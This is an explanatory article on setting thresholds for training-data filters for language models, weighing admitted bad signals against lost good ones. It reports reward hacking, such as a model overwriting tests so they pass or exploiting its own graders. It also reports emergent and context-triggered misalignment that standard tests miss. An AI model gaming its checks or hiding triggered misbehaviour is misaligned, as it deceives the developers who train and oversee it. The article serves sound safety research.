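# Filtering training signals when admitting a bad one costs more than losing a good one

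## Training signals, filters and their two kinds of error

A language model learns through many small corrections to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A training signal is anything that drives these corrections, such as web text whose next word the model must predict, a worked example of a good answer, a person's judgement that one answer is better than another, or a numerical reward for solving a problem. Developers never use every signal they could collect. A filter is anything they use to decide which signals the model may learn from, including rules, classifiers, human reviewers and other models.

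Filters discard some signals that would have taught the intended behaviour (lost good signals) and let through some that teach something else (admitted bad signals). A stricter filter usually loses more good signals and admits fewer bad ones. Many developers gladly accept this trade-off because they assume that losing a good signal does little harm and admitting a bad one does a lot. How well that assumption holds depends partly on where in training the filter is applied.

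### Where developers filter

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report that most leading developers run at least basic filters over this text as part of their safety work. Anthropic, for example, lists deduplication and classification among the methods it used on the data for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model. Filters often work in stages. One design in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on removing hazardous biology from training data, checks every document against a list of blocked terms and sends any document containing two or more of them to a trained classifier for a decision.

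After pretraining, developers teach the model how to answer people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict those marks, and its scores serve as the reward for training the first model. The marks are noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that an automatic label checker flagged 39% of the 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF, a common public dataset, as potentially wrong. A flag doesn't prove a mistake, since preferences have no answer key. A mark can also be accurate but unsuitable for teaching safety, because the safer of two answers may still be unsafe. Annotators marked the safer answer in another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a model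 acting as judge found 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe.

Constitutional training uses a model to do much of this judging, guided by a written set of principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model answer harmful prompts, criticise each answer against a principle and rewrite it. They then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples). In a second phase, a model picked the better of two answers, and those picks trained a preference model as in RLHF. Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude now uses its constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) also filtered the training stories it generated. A model rewrote each draft against a reference document, and a further call scored the result on two scales. Only stories that scored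 at least 8 out of 10 on both went into training.

In rejection sampling, the developer samples several answers to each problem from a model, keeps those with a correct final answer and fine-tunes the model on them (*Beyond Rejection Sampling*, 2026). For coding agents, the check is usually a test suite. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method as discarding every run whose final code change fails the tests.

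Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same kind of check but turns the result into a reward. A program compares an answer with a key, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the approach. Its developers paired these rewards with GRPO, a method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Answers that fail the check stay in the calculation.

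### A right answer that fails and a cheat that passes

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks that developers have used to measure coding models. One task is to change pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, so that its diagrams take account of type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the task description. A model can therefore solve the problem correctly but fail with an import error because it gave its function a different name, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. If a developer used those tests to choose training data, they would discard this correct repair and lose a good signal.

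Suppose another answer to the same task leaves the defect alone and overwrites the test code so that every test reports success. The answer passes and enters training as an example of good work, which makes it an admitted bad signal. Gupta and Joshi describe two studies in which models had this kind of access to their own graders and some learned to use it. Less blatant cases involve no tampering. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs those tests omit. It shows that when training rewards such answers, the average reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls.

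Both errors are common enough to matter, and the same test suite can produce both. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, since the review covered only tasks that a strong model had trouble solving. Tests can also accept bad work. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker that found a known-wrong code change that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from the same benchmark. A successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has both problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, some because overly strict tests fail correct work and some because thin tests pass incomplete fixes.

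Researchers usually call the two errors false positives and false negatives, but which error is which depends on what the filter was built to find, since that is what counts as a "positive". In 2022, OpenAI used "false positive" for a harmless image that a classifier flagged as violent or sexual when it filtered the training images for its picture generator DALL·E 2. Gupta and Joshi use the term for a wrong answer that earns a reward. Precision and recall, the two usual measures of a classifier, also swap roles between these two usages.

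| Term | Filter built to find bad items | Filter built to find good items |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Lost good signal | Admitted bad signal |
| False negative | Admitted bad signal | Lost good signal |
| Precision | Share of removed items that are bad | Share of accepted items that are good |
| Recall | Share of bad items that the filter removes | Share of good items that the filter accepts |
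| Usual effect of more strictness | Recall up, precision down | Precision up, recall down |

So "favour recall over precision" means being strict when cleaning web text but lenient when grading maths answers.

### The premise that lost signal is cheap

The usual reasons for filtering strictly are that data is plentiful, that a developer can add more later, and that learned behaviour is hard to remove. OpenAI justified its thresholds for DALL·E 2 this way. Rathi and Radford say that it is extremely hard to remove a capability from a pretrained model, and that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning.

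Some experiments also support this. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that safety filtering during pretraining caused no systematic loss of quality in image generators, although later fine-tuning reduced the safety benefit. For automatic checkers, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) found that among noisy rewards that were equally informative overall, accepting wrong answers often did more damage than rejecting right ones.

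The two errors also differ in how easily they can be corrected, though this gets less attention. A developer who keeps the rejected signals can re-examine them. In one audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses turned out to be correct. But an admitted bad signal has already changed the model by the time anyone looks, and it is also hard to find. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record, with every prompt, answer and verdict, is not enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong without a separate check of correctness.

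These grounds don't always hold, though. Web text is plentiful, but careful human comparisons and solutions to hard problems are much less so. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which reduced 92,840 pairs to 10,931, or 11.8%. A developer who filters at that rate may run out of data.

Relying on more data later assumes that the filter discards all kinds of good signal evenly. If it mostly discards one kind, such as correct answers in an unusual format, new data that goes through the same filter will again be short of that kind. The argument also assumes that rejected signals don't affect the model, which is false in RLVR, where a rejected answer gets a low reward and the model learns from that reward.

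### Slowing and distortion

When a filter loses good signals evenly, it slows training, so the model learns the same behaviour but needs more data, samples or training steps. When the losses are uneven, the filter distorts training, and the model learns a different behaviour because the surviving signals differ in kind from the full set.

A short formula separates them. Let p(x) be the share of good signals that are of kind x before filtering, and let a(x) be the acceptance rate, the fraction of that kind which the filter lets through. Then the share of kind x among the survivors is

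p(x | accepted) = p(x) · a(x) / A

where A is the overall acceptance rate, the sum of p(x) · a(x) over all kinds. If a(x) is the same for every kind, it equals A and cancels. The mix stays as it was, and the developer needs 1/A times as much raw material for the same amount of training. That is pure slowing. If a(x) varies, the mix shifts.

Suppose a filter screens 1,000 good documents, half on one topic and half on another, and rejects 10% of the first topic and 50% of the second. That leaves 450 documents on the first topic and 250 on the second, so the split has gone from 50–50 to about 64–36. Collecting ten times as many documents would leave 4,500 and 2,500. This makes up for the slowing caused by having fewer documents, but it doesn't correct the distortion, because the split is still about 64–36.

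The share of correct answers that a checker accepts can vary widely by topic. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Difficulty can matter even more. One checker that works without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. If that checker were used to filter training data, the correct responses lost would come mainly from hard problems, where the model has the most left to learn.

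A filter can shift the mix of training data even when it makes no errors. In rejection sampling, a problem that the model solves 95% of the time yields 19 times as many accepted solutions as one it solves 5% of the time. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* found that its model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and nearly always failed about 18%. One remedy is to spend more attempts where the model fails. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives every problem 2 attempts, those still unsolved another 10, and the remainder 100. This restores some of the balance but takes more computing time.

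This kind of selection can also be deliberate. The formula is a standard result about rejection sampling, and *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) uses a version of it as a substitute for reinforcement learning. If the chance of accepting a sample rises exponentially with its reward, the accepted samples follow the same distribution that training would aim for if it maximised reward with a penalty for departing from the original model.

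The formula describes the data, and the model's behaviour need not change in proportion. A model may learn a topic well from 36% of the mix. Slower learning can also leave a developer with a worse model. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random checker errors mostly slow learning, but add that they also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

### Dropped, scored as a failure, or rewritten

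The formula assumes that a rejected signal disappears. That is true of pretraining filters and rejection sampling, where the model loses whatever it would have learned from a wrongly rejected item. But a filter can also reject only part of an item. Slinko and colleagues had a model judge each step of failed coding runs, then trained on the sound steps and kept the faulty ones only as context. This improved the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% when failed runs were discarded entirely, so much of the discarded material was evidently useful for training.

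In RLVR, a rejected answer stays in the update and counts as a failure. The pylint repair with the unexpected function name, for example, earns 0. If another attempt in the same group earns 1, GRPO makes the correct repair less likely in future. If every attempt earns 0, the group has no effect on the model. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. This could happen even if the checker never accepted a bad answer.

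Scoring a bad answer as a failure works well when the verdict is right. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for models that cheat on their checks, compared several remedies. Penalizing detected cheating and removing cheating examples before fine-tuning both kept cheating below 20% and preserved real performance. Both remedies relied on some knowledge of which answers were actually cheats, which an ordinary filter lacks.

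A developer can also relabel the signal, by correcting a wrong preference mark or rewriting a poor answer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of conversations in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas, with each response rewritten by Claude to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Models trained on the rewritten responses misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios, compared with 19% when the drafts were used unchanged. This comparison doesn't show how well dropping the weak drafts would have worked. In a separate experiment with different data, the same researchers used a judge to keep only transcripts where the model had behaved well, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting keeps the prompt and the situation, which dropping would lose, but a bad rewrite admits a bad signal into training.

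## How to set a filter's threshold from costs and error rates

Most filters score each item and start rejecting at a threshold that someone has to choose. The threshold determines the filter's pair of error rates, called its operating point. Spam filtering, fraud detection and medical testing involve the same choice, and the standard way to make it requires only two numbers besides the error rates. One is the base rate, the share of items that are bad before filtering. The other is the cost ratio k, the harm of admitting one bad signal divided by the harm of losing one good signal.

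A developer would work in this order:

1. Estimate the base rate by having people check a random sample of unfiltered items.
2. Run the filter on audited items, whose true status is known, and record both error rates at every threshold. Plotted against each other, they form the ROC curve.
3. State the cost ratio, or a range for it.
4. Choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost.
5. Repeat with higher and lower cost ratios to see whether the choice changes.

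The share of items that a filter rejects is a poor estimate of the base rate of bad items. If 2% of a pool is bad, a filter that rejects 90% of the bad items and 5% of the good ones will reject 6.7% of the pool, because good items are so much more numerous. A developer who knows both rejection rates can recover the base rate by subtracting the rate for good items from the overall rate, then dividing by the difference between the rates for bad and good items: (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 2%.

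The cost ratio is harder to estimate, and it's easy to measure its two terms from different baselines. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends using one baseline for all costs and benefits. For a training filter, a natural baseline is the same training run without the item. Rejecting the item leaves the run at the baseline, admitting a good item improves it by some amount g, and admitting a bad item worsens it by some amount h, so k = h/g. Adding a credit for "harm avoided" when the filter rejects a bad item would count h twice.

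### The rule for one item

Suppose an item has probability p of being bad, and count the harm of losing a good signal as 1. Admitting the item has an expected cost of p · k. Rejecting it has an expected cost of 1 − p, the chance that it was good. Rejection is cheaper when p · k > 1 − p, which rearranges to

reject when p > 1 / (1 + k)

If the errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. At k = 9 it is 10%, and at k = 50 it is just under 2%, so it can be right to reject an item that is 97% likely to be good. The ratio can also differ between items. In Elkan's credit card fraud example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the size of the payment. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) also gives every example its own cost. A developer might use k = 10 for rude comments and k = 1,000 for weapons instructions, which puts the thresholds at about 9% and 0.1%.

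The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the items given a 10% chance of being bad, about 10% really are. Classifiers often fail this test because of how developers train them. Bad items are rare, so a developer may train on a sample that is half bad, and the classifier's probabilities will then be far too high for a pool that is 2% bad. Elkan proves a correction for this, which is simplest in terms of odds (the probability of being bad divided by the probability of being good):

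odds in the pool = classifier's odds × (bad-to-good ratio in the pool) / (bad-to-good ratio in the training sample)

An item that this classifier scores at 50% has only a 2% chance of being bad in the real pool, so for k = 50 the right threshold on the classifier's scale is about 50%. A developer who applied the 2% threshold without the correction would be filtering as though k were 2,450. The correction assumes that the bad items in the sample resemble the bad items in the pool, and likewise for the good ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) combines this kind of adjustment with a cost-based threshold for medical classifiers.

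Some classifiers rank items well but give unreliable probabilities. Elkan says this is typical of naive Bayes, which treats each word as independent evidence and tends to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1. With such classifiers, a developer can ignore the probabilities and choose the threshold from measured error rates.

### The best point on the ROC curve

Put the share of bad items admitted on the horizontal axis (x) and the share of good items accepted on the vertical axis (y). A perfect filter would sit at the top left. With base rate π, the expected cost per item is

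cost = π · k · x + (1 − π) · (1 − y)

Loosening the filter slightly moves the operating point up and to the right. It admits a little more of the bad, at a cost of π · k for each unit of x, and recovers some of the good, worth 1 − π for each unit of y. Loosening pays as long as the curve is steeper than the ratio of those two amounts, so on a smooth curve the best point is where

slope = π · k / (1 − π)

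A high slope means a strict filter, near the left end of the curve. With a base rate of 2% and k = 50, the slope is 0.02 × 50 / 0.98, or about 1, because good items outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, which nearly cancels the k of 50. The developer should then give equal weight to a percentage point of either error, which means maximising y − x, known as Youden's J. If 20% of the pool were bad, the same k would give a slope of 12.5 and a much stricter filter.

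Other sources often draw the curve the other way round. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (2000), plot the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged. If "positive" means bad, the slope on their axes is the inverse, (1 − π) / (π · k). Using one formula with the other curve would turn the slope of 12.5 into 0.08 and produce a very different threshold.

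The curve doesn't depend on the base rate, because each axis is a rate within one group. A developer can therefore measure it on a sample with extra bad items, as long as these resemble the bad items in the pool, and account for the base rate afterwards.

### Two filters compared

Suppose 2% of a pool of 100,000 items are bad. Filter A rejects 90% of the bad items and 5% of the good ones, so it admits 200 bad items and loses 4,900 good ones. Filter B rejects 99% of the bad items and 30% of the good ones, so it admits 20 and loses 29,400. Switching from A to B keeps out 180 more bad items but loses 24,500 more good ones. If admitting a bad item costs k times as much as losing a good one, B is better only if 180 · k > 24,500, or k is above about 136.

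The table gives the total cost of each option, counted in lost good signals.

| Cost ratio k | No filter | Filter A | Filter B | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 5,300 | 29,440 | 98,000 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 14,900 | 30,400 | 98,000 |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 104,900 | 39,400 | 98,000 |
| 5,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,004,900 | 129,400 | 98,000 |

Filter A has the lowest cost for k between about 2.7 and 136, and filter B has the lowest cost from 136 to 3,430. Above 3,430, the developer would do better to abandon the source. These ranges are wide, so a rough estimate of k is often enough. If the developer is confident that k lies between 20 and 100, for example, filter A is best across that whole range and the estimate doesn't need refining. Provost and Fawcett make this check by converting a range of costs into a range of slopes and seeing which classifiers are best within it.

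When the range straddles a boundary, the developer should use the average of the plausible values, weighted by probability, because the total cost rises linearly with k. Using the most likely value instead can lead to the wrong choice. For example, if k has a 90% chance of being 50 and a 10% chance of being 2,000, the average is 245, which favours filter B, even though filter A would be better nine times out of ten.

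The base rate is worth checking in the same way. If 10% of the pool were bad, filter B would be the better choice once k passed 25. If only 0.5% were bad, k would have to exceed about 553. Two developers with the same filters and views about harm could correctly choose different thresholds because different shares of their raw data are bad.

### Capping the admission rate

Sometimes nobody can justify a value for k, for example because the harm is severe but has never been measured. The developer can instead cap the share of bad items that the filter admits, then choose the threshold that loses the fewest good items within that cap. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach.

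Suppose the developer can admit at most 5% of the bad items. Filter A admits 10% of the bad items and loses about 5% of the good ones, while filter B admits 1% of the bad and loses 30% of the good. Provost and Fawcett show that a developer can achieve any combination of error rates on the straight line between those of two filters by randomly assigning items to one or the other. Sending 44% of items through A and 56% through B admits 5% of the bad items and loses about 19% of the good ones. An intermediate threshold on a single filter may do better.

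Setting the threshold where the measured admission rate equals the cap leaves no safety margin. A measured rate is as likely to be too low as too high, so the true rate will exceed the cap about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each and chose a threshold on each to keep the measured rate within 5%. The true rate was below 5% in only about half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which averages the measured rate over several subsets of the data, did no better.

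Their remedy is to set aside n known bad items that played no part in training the filter and rank them by how good the filter rates them, from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score of the item at rank r, and the filter admits only items that score higher. The chance that the true admission rate exceeds the cap α is then at most

Σ (from j = r to n) C(n, j) · (1 − α)^j · α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The developer picks the smallest r that brings this below a tolerated risk, such as 5%. With 500 held-out bad items and a 5% cap, that threshold lets through 16 of them, where the obvious method would allow 25. The guarantee lapses if later bad items differ from the held-out ones, as they might if someone is trying to get past the filter.

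A developer who sets a cap still needs to compare harms. One who caps the share of bad items admitted at 1%, and therefore uses filter B when A was available, acts as though one bad item does more harm than losing 136 good ones. Calculating this implied ratio helps check whether the cap is reasonable. Because the cap applies to a rate, the filter still meets it if the number of bad items in the pool doubles, even though the number admitted also doubles.

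### Two thresholds with review between them

A filter can also accept the items that look clearly good, reject those that look clearly bad and send the rest to a human reviewer. Let a review cost c, in the same unit as a lost good signal, and suppose for now that reviewers make no mistakes. Accepting an item without review is cheaper when p · k < c, and rejecting it without review is cheaper when 1 − p < c. The two thresholds are therefore

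accept when p < c / k; reject when p > 1 − c; otherwise review

If admitting a bad signal costs 50 times as much as losing a good one (k = 50), and a review costs a tenth as much as losing a good one, the filter accepts items with less than a 0.2% probability of being bad, rejects those above 90%, and sends the rest to a reviewer. The items sent for review could be a very large share of the pool.

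Reviewers make mistakes, and a high cost ratio magnifies the effect. Suppose k = 50 and reviewers admit 5% of the bad items they see and reject 5% of the good ones. Including those errors in the cost of a review raises the lower threshold only from 0.2% to 0.3%, but it lowers the upper threshold from 90% to about 25%. The filter should therefore reject an item with a 40% chance of being bad instead of sending it to review, because the risk that the reviewer admits a bad item is too high.

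If reviewers can't check every item, they should start with those near the single-item threshold of 1/(1 + k). Admitting and rejecting have nearly equal expected losses there, so an accurate review saves the most. When k = 50, these are items with about a 2% chance of being bad. Items near 50% are already clear rejections, even though the classifier is least certain about them.

### Training the classifier on the costs

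Moving the threshold doesn't change the classifier. A developer could also build the costs into the classifier's training by making some mistakes count more than others, but Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that this can backfire.

They tested deep neural networks that diagnosed conditions from chest X-rays, and vision transformers, a more recent kind of network, that classified photographs from CIFAR, a standard image collection. In most of the experiments, one class, such as pneumonia, counted 99 times as much as any other. The researchers trained some models with those weights. They trained others without them and applied the weights to the predicted probabilities afterwards. The table gives five-run averages of the weighted error, which weighted training is meant to reduce, and of a decision score for the final classifications.

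| Emphasised class | Weighted error (lower is better): weights in training | Weighted error: weights applied afterwards | Decision score (higher is better): weights in training | Decision score: weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
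| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights afterwards gave a lower weighted error in every case. The decisions improved much less, and not at all for two of the X-ray conditions. A filter is used to make decisions, so the practical gain may be small. The tasks also had many classes, whereas most filters only separate good from bad. Autor and colleagues describe earlier results on two-class problems as broadly consistent with theirs, but they found a significant penalty only with many classes.

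Their explanation is that heavy weights reduce the benefit of telling cases apart during training. If missing pneumonia counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, the best output is 96% for an X-ray with a 20% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 60% chance. Learning to distinguish these two patients barely changes the output, so training does little to encourage it. The adjustment afterwards is still essential, because models trained without weights and left unadjusted did significantly worse on the weighted error than models trained with weights.

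Bach, Heckerman and Horvitz (2006), in *Considering Cost Asymmetry in Learning Classifiers*, seem to recommend the opposite. They studied linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Moving the threshold only shifts the line, while retraining with different costs can also change its angle. They trained classifiers across the whole range of cost ratios, tried every threshold on each, and kept the best combination. On the data used to choose it, this combination can't do worse than moving the threshold alone, because the candidates include every option available that way.

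Bach and colleagues compared their full search on 11 datasets with a simpler method, which trains a classifier once at the stated costs and then adjusts its threshold. Depending on the dataset, the full search was significantly better on new data at between 0% and 26% of the cost settings. Skipping the threshold adjustment sometimes made a much larger difference. In the most extreme result on one synthetic dataset, training at the stated costs without adjusting the threshold gave a cost of 37, while either method reduced it to about 1.5.

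The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Both find that simply training at the stated cost ratio works poorly. Bach and colleagues also show mathematically that when the stated ratio is extreme, the training ratio should almost always be less extreme. On one dataset with costs of about 18 to 1, their search selected equal costs for training, which is what Autor and colleagues recommend. But Bach and colleagues found no general rule for choosing the training ratio in advance.

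The size of the model probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, construct a problem in which the best boundary tilts as the costs change. A linear model trained without costs learns the wrong tilt, and changing the threshold can't fix it. A model flexible enough to learn the true probabilities avoids this error. On real datasets, they found the gap mainly with very simple models.

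In *Learning at Low False Positive Rates* (2006), Yih, Goodman and Hulten trained simple spam classifiers on 765,000 Hotmail messages, treating lost good mail as a worse error than missed spam. Elkan had argued that weighting the training data would make little difference to naive Bayes. But Yih and colleagues found that, at the same rate of lost good mail, counting good mail ten times as heavily in training reduced missed spam by about 10% with naive Bayes and 18% with logistic regression, compared with moving the threshold alone.

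For a filter built on a large neural network, the sensible default is to train without cost weights and adjust the threshold afterwards. For web-scale text, a developer might prefer a small linear classifier because it takes little compute to run. That classifier is worth training at several cost ratios and comparing the resulting versions on held-out data. In both cases, the developer should use audited items to set the final threshold.

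### Where a fixed cost ratio fails

All these calculations assume that the tenth admitted bad item does as much harm as the thousandth. Harm may instead jump once the model has trained on enough bad examples to learn the behaviour. If the full harm appeared at 100 bad items and none before that, filter A, which admits 200, would lose 4,900 good items without preventing any harm, while filter B, which admits 20, would prevent all of it. If the jump came at 1,000, filter A would be enough, and filter B would lose another 24,500 good items without preventing any more harm. No single value of k can represent both cases, so the developer has to run experiments to compare the total harm from 2,000, 200 and 20 bad items.

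The value of each good item also usually falls as good items accumulate, so losing the first thousand from a large pool does less harm than losing the last thousand. This makes strict filtering harder to justify as the pool shrinks. For example, if the value of a dataset grows with the logarithm of its size, the break-even point between filters A and B rises from 136 to about 166, with k measured at the full pool size.

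A surplus of data has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer can train on only 60,000 items. Both filters leave more than that, so the developer wouldn't need the extra good items that filter B loses. A random 60,000 items from filter A's output would contain about 129 bad ones, compared with about 17 from filter B's. Filter B is then better at any cost ratio, unless its losses are uneven enough to distort what the model learns.

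The value of k also depends on what happens to rejected items. RLVR scores a wrongly rejected answer as a failure, which does more harm than dropping it would, so k is lower for RLVR than for a filter that drops rejected items. A ratio estimated for a pretraining filter therefore shouldn't be used for a reward checker.

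## How much harm a bad training example does

To compare admitting a bad signal with losing a good one, a developer needs to know how much harm the bad one does. Researchers measure this by mixing known bad examples into good training data in increasing amounts and observing how the model changes. Many of these experiments study emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

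### Mixing bad answers into good ones

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. They asked the model 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Mild misalignment appeared once subtly wrong health advice made up 25% of the examples, whereas insecure code had to make up 75%. They warn that these figures aren't a lower bound, because others have altered a model's behaviour with much smaller shares.

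Wang and colleagues split the model's internal activity into separate features and found one that responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Amplifying this feature in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced the misalignment. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

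Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, with between 10% and 90% of them wrong. Their results don't show what they conclude, that performance and safety drop dramatically when just 10% of the data is wrong. The table covers models trained on obviously wrong examples. The middle columns give the number of answers, out of about 100 in the model's own field, that an AI judge rated poor or dangerous. The last column gives the finance models' rate of harmful answers to questions outside finance.

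| Share of bad examples | Code | Finance | Health | Law | Finance model, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0% |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 | 22.5% |

The share of finance answers that the judge rated excellent did fall sharply with 10% bad data, from 89% to 16%. But it was 14% with 25% bad data and 17% with 50%, so the bad examples probably weren't the cause. Fine-tuning of any kind may have made the answers less polished. Ouyang and colleagues didn't train a model on correct examples alone, which would have settled the question.

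### Why the thresholds differ

Wang and colleagues think bad code did less damage than bad advice partly because they generated the two datasets with different methods. The models trained on bad code also tended to answer questions with more code, which the grader didn't count as misaligned.

The measured harm also depends on the scoring. Studies of emergent misalignment usually have a model score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reported rate of misalignment depends on both cut-offs. Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader than Betley and colleagues, so the same model could count as misaligned in one study but not in the other.

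Low rates of misalignment are especially hard to interpret because they might come from unusual data in general. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, describes models fine-tuned on odd but harmless data, including a set of scatological preferences. By the usual cut-offs, 4.5% to 5.9% of their coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study of a model trained on deliberately bad code. A mixing experiment therefore needs a comparison model trained on equally unusual but harmless examples.

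### Misalignment that appears only in context

A model can also pass these tests and still have learned to misbehave. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They generated 3,000 recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 harmless recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea.

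GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions at any of the three shares of poisonous recipes, but it did give them to the sea versions, and more often as the share rose. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time to a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 8.7% to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, and 1.4% to a request for guests at a seafood dinner party. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so that test did not reveal the misalignment either.

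In a second experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% and GPT-4.1's below 2.1%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The rates rose when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the coding examples. With 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. At 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Models trained on as little as 5% insecure code showed some misalignment under this instruction.

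For GPT-4o, most of the harm came from the first fifth of the bad data. A filter that reduced insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% would lower the misalignment rate under the coding instruction by less than 3 percentage points. For some questions, the rate fell as the share of bad data rose, consistently across repeated training runs.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts the model's general tendencies and teaches habits tied to particular contexts. Good examples from other contexts limit the general shift but have much less effect on the habits. The researchers found a similar problem with inoculation prompting, in which training prompts describe the bad behaviour as acceptable.

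The split can also arise without any benign data. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was trained only on harmful medical examples that carried a trigger. It gave misaligned answers to 22.8% of prompts with the trigger and to none without it. With the largest amount of benign data in the training set, the rate on prompts with the trigger was still 18.5%.

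A filter that removes most of the bad examples can therefore produce a model that behaves well on standard questions and misbehaves elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know what the bad data looked like is unlikely to guess the cues that trigger the misbehaviour. But a developer who runs a filter can start with test prompts modelled on the rejected items, because the bad items that the filter missed probably resemble some of those it caught.

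### How well clean training undoes the harm

Admitting a bad training example matters much less if a little clean data can undo its effect. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but both are far fewer than the 6,000 that had caused the misalignment.

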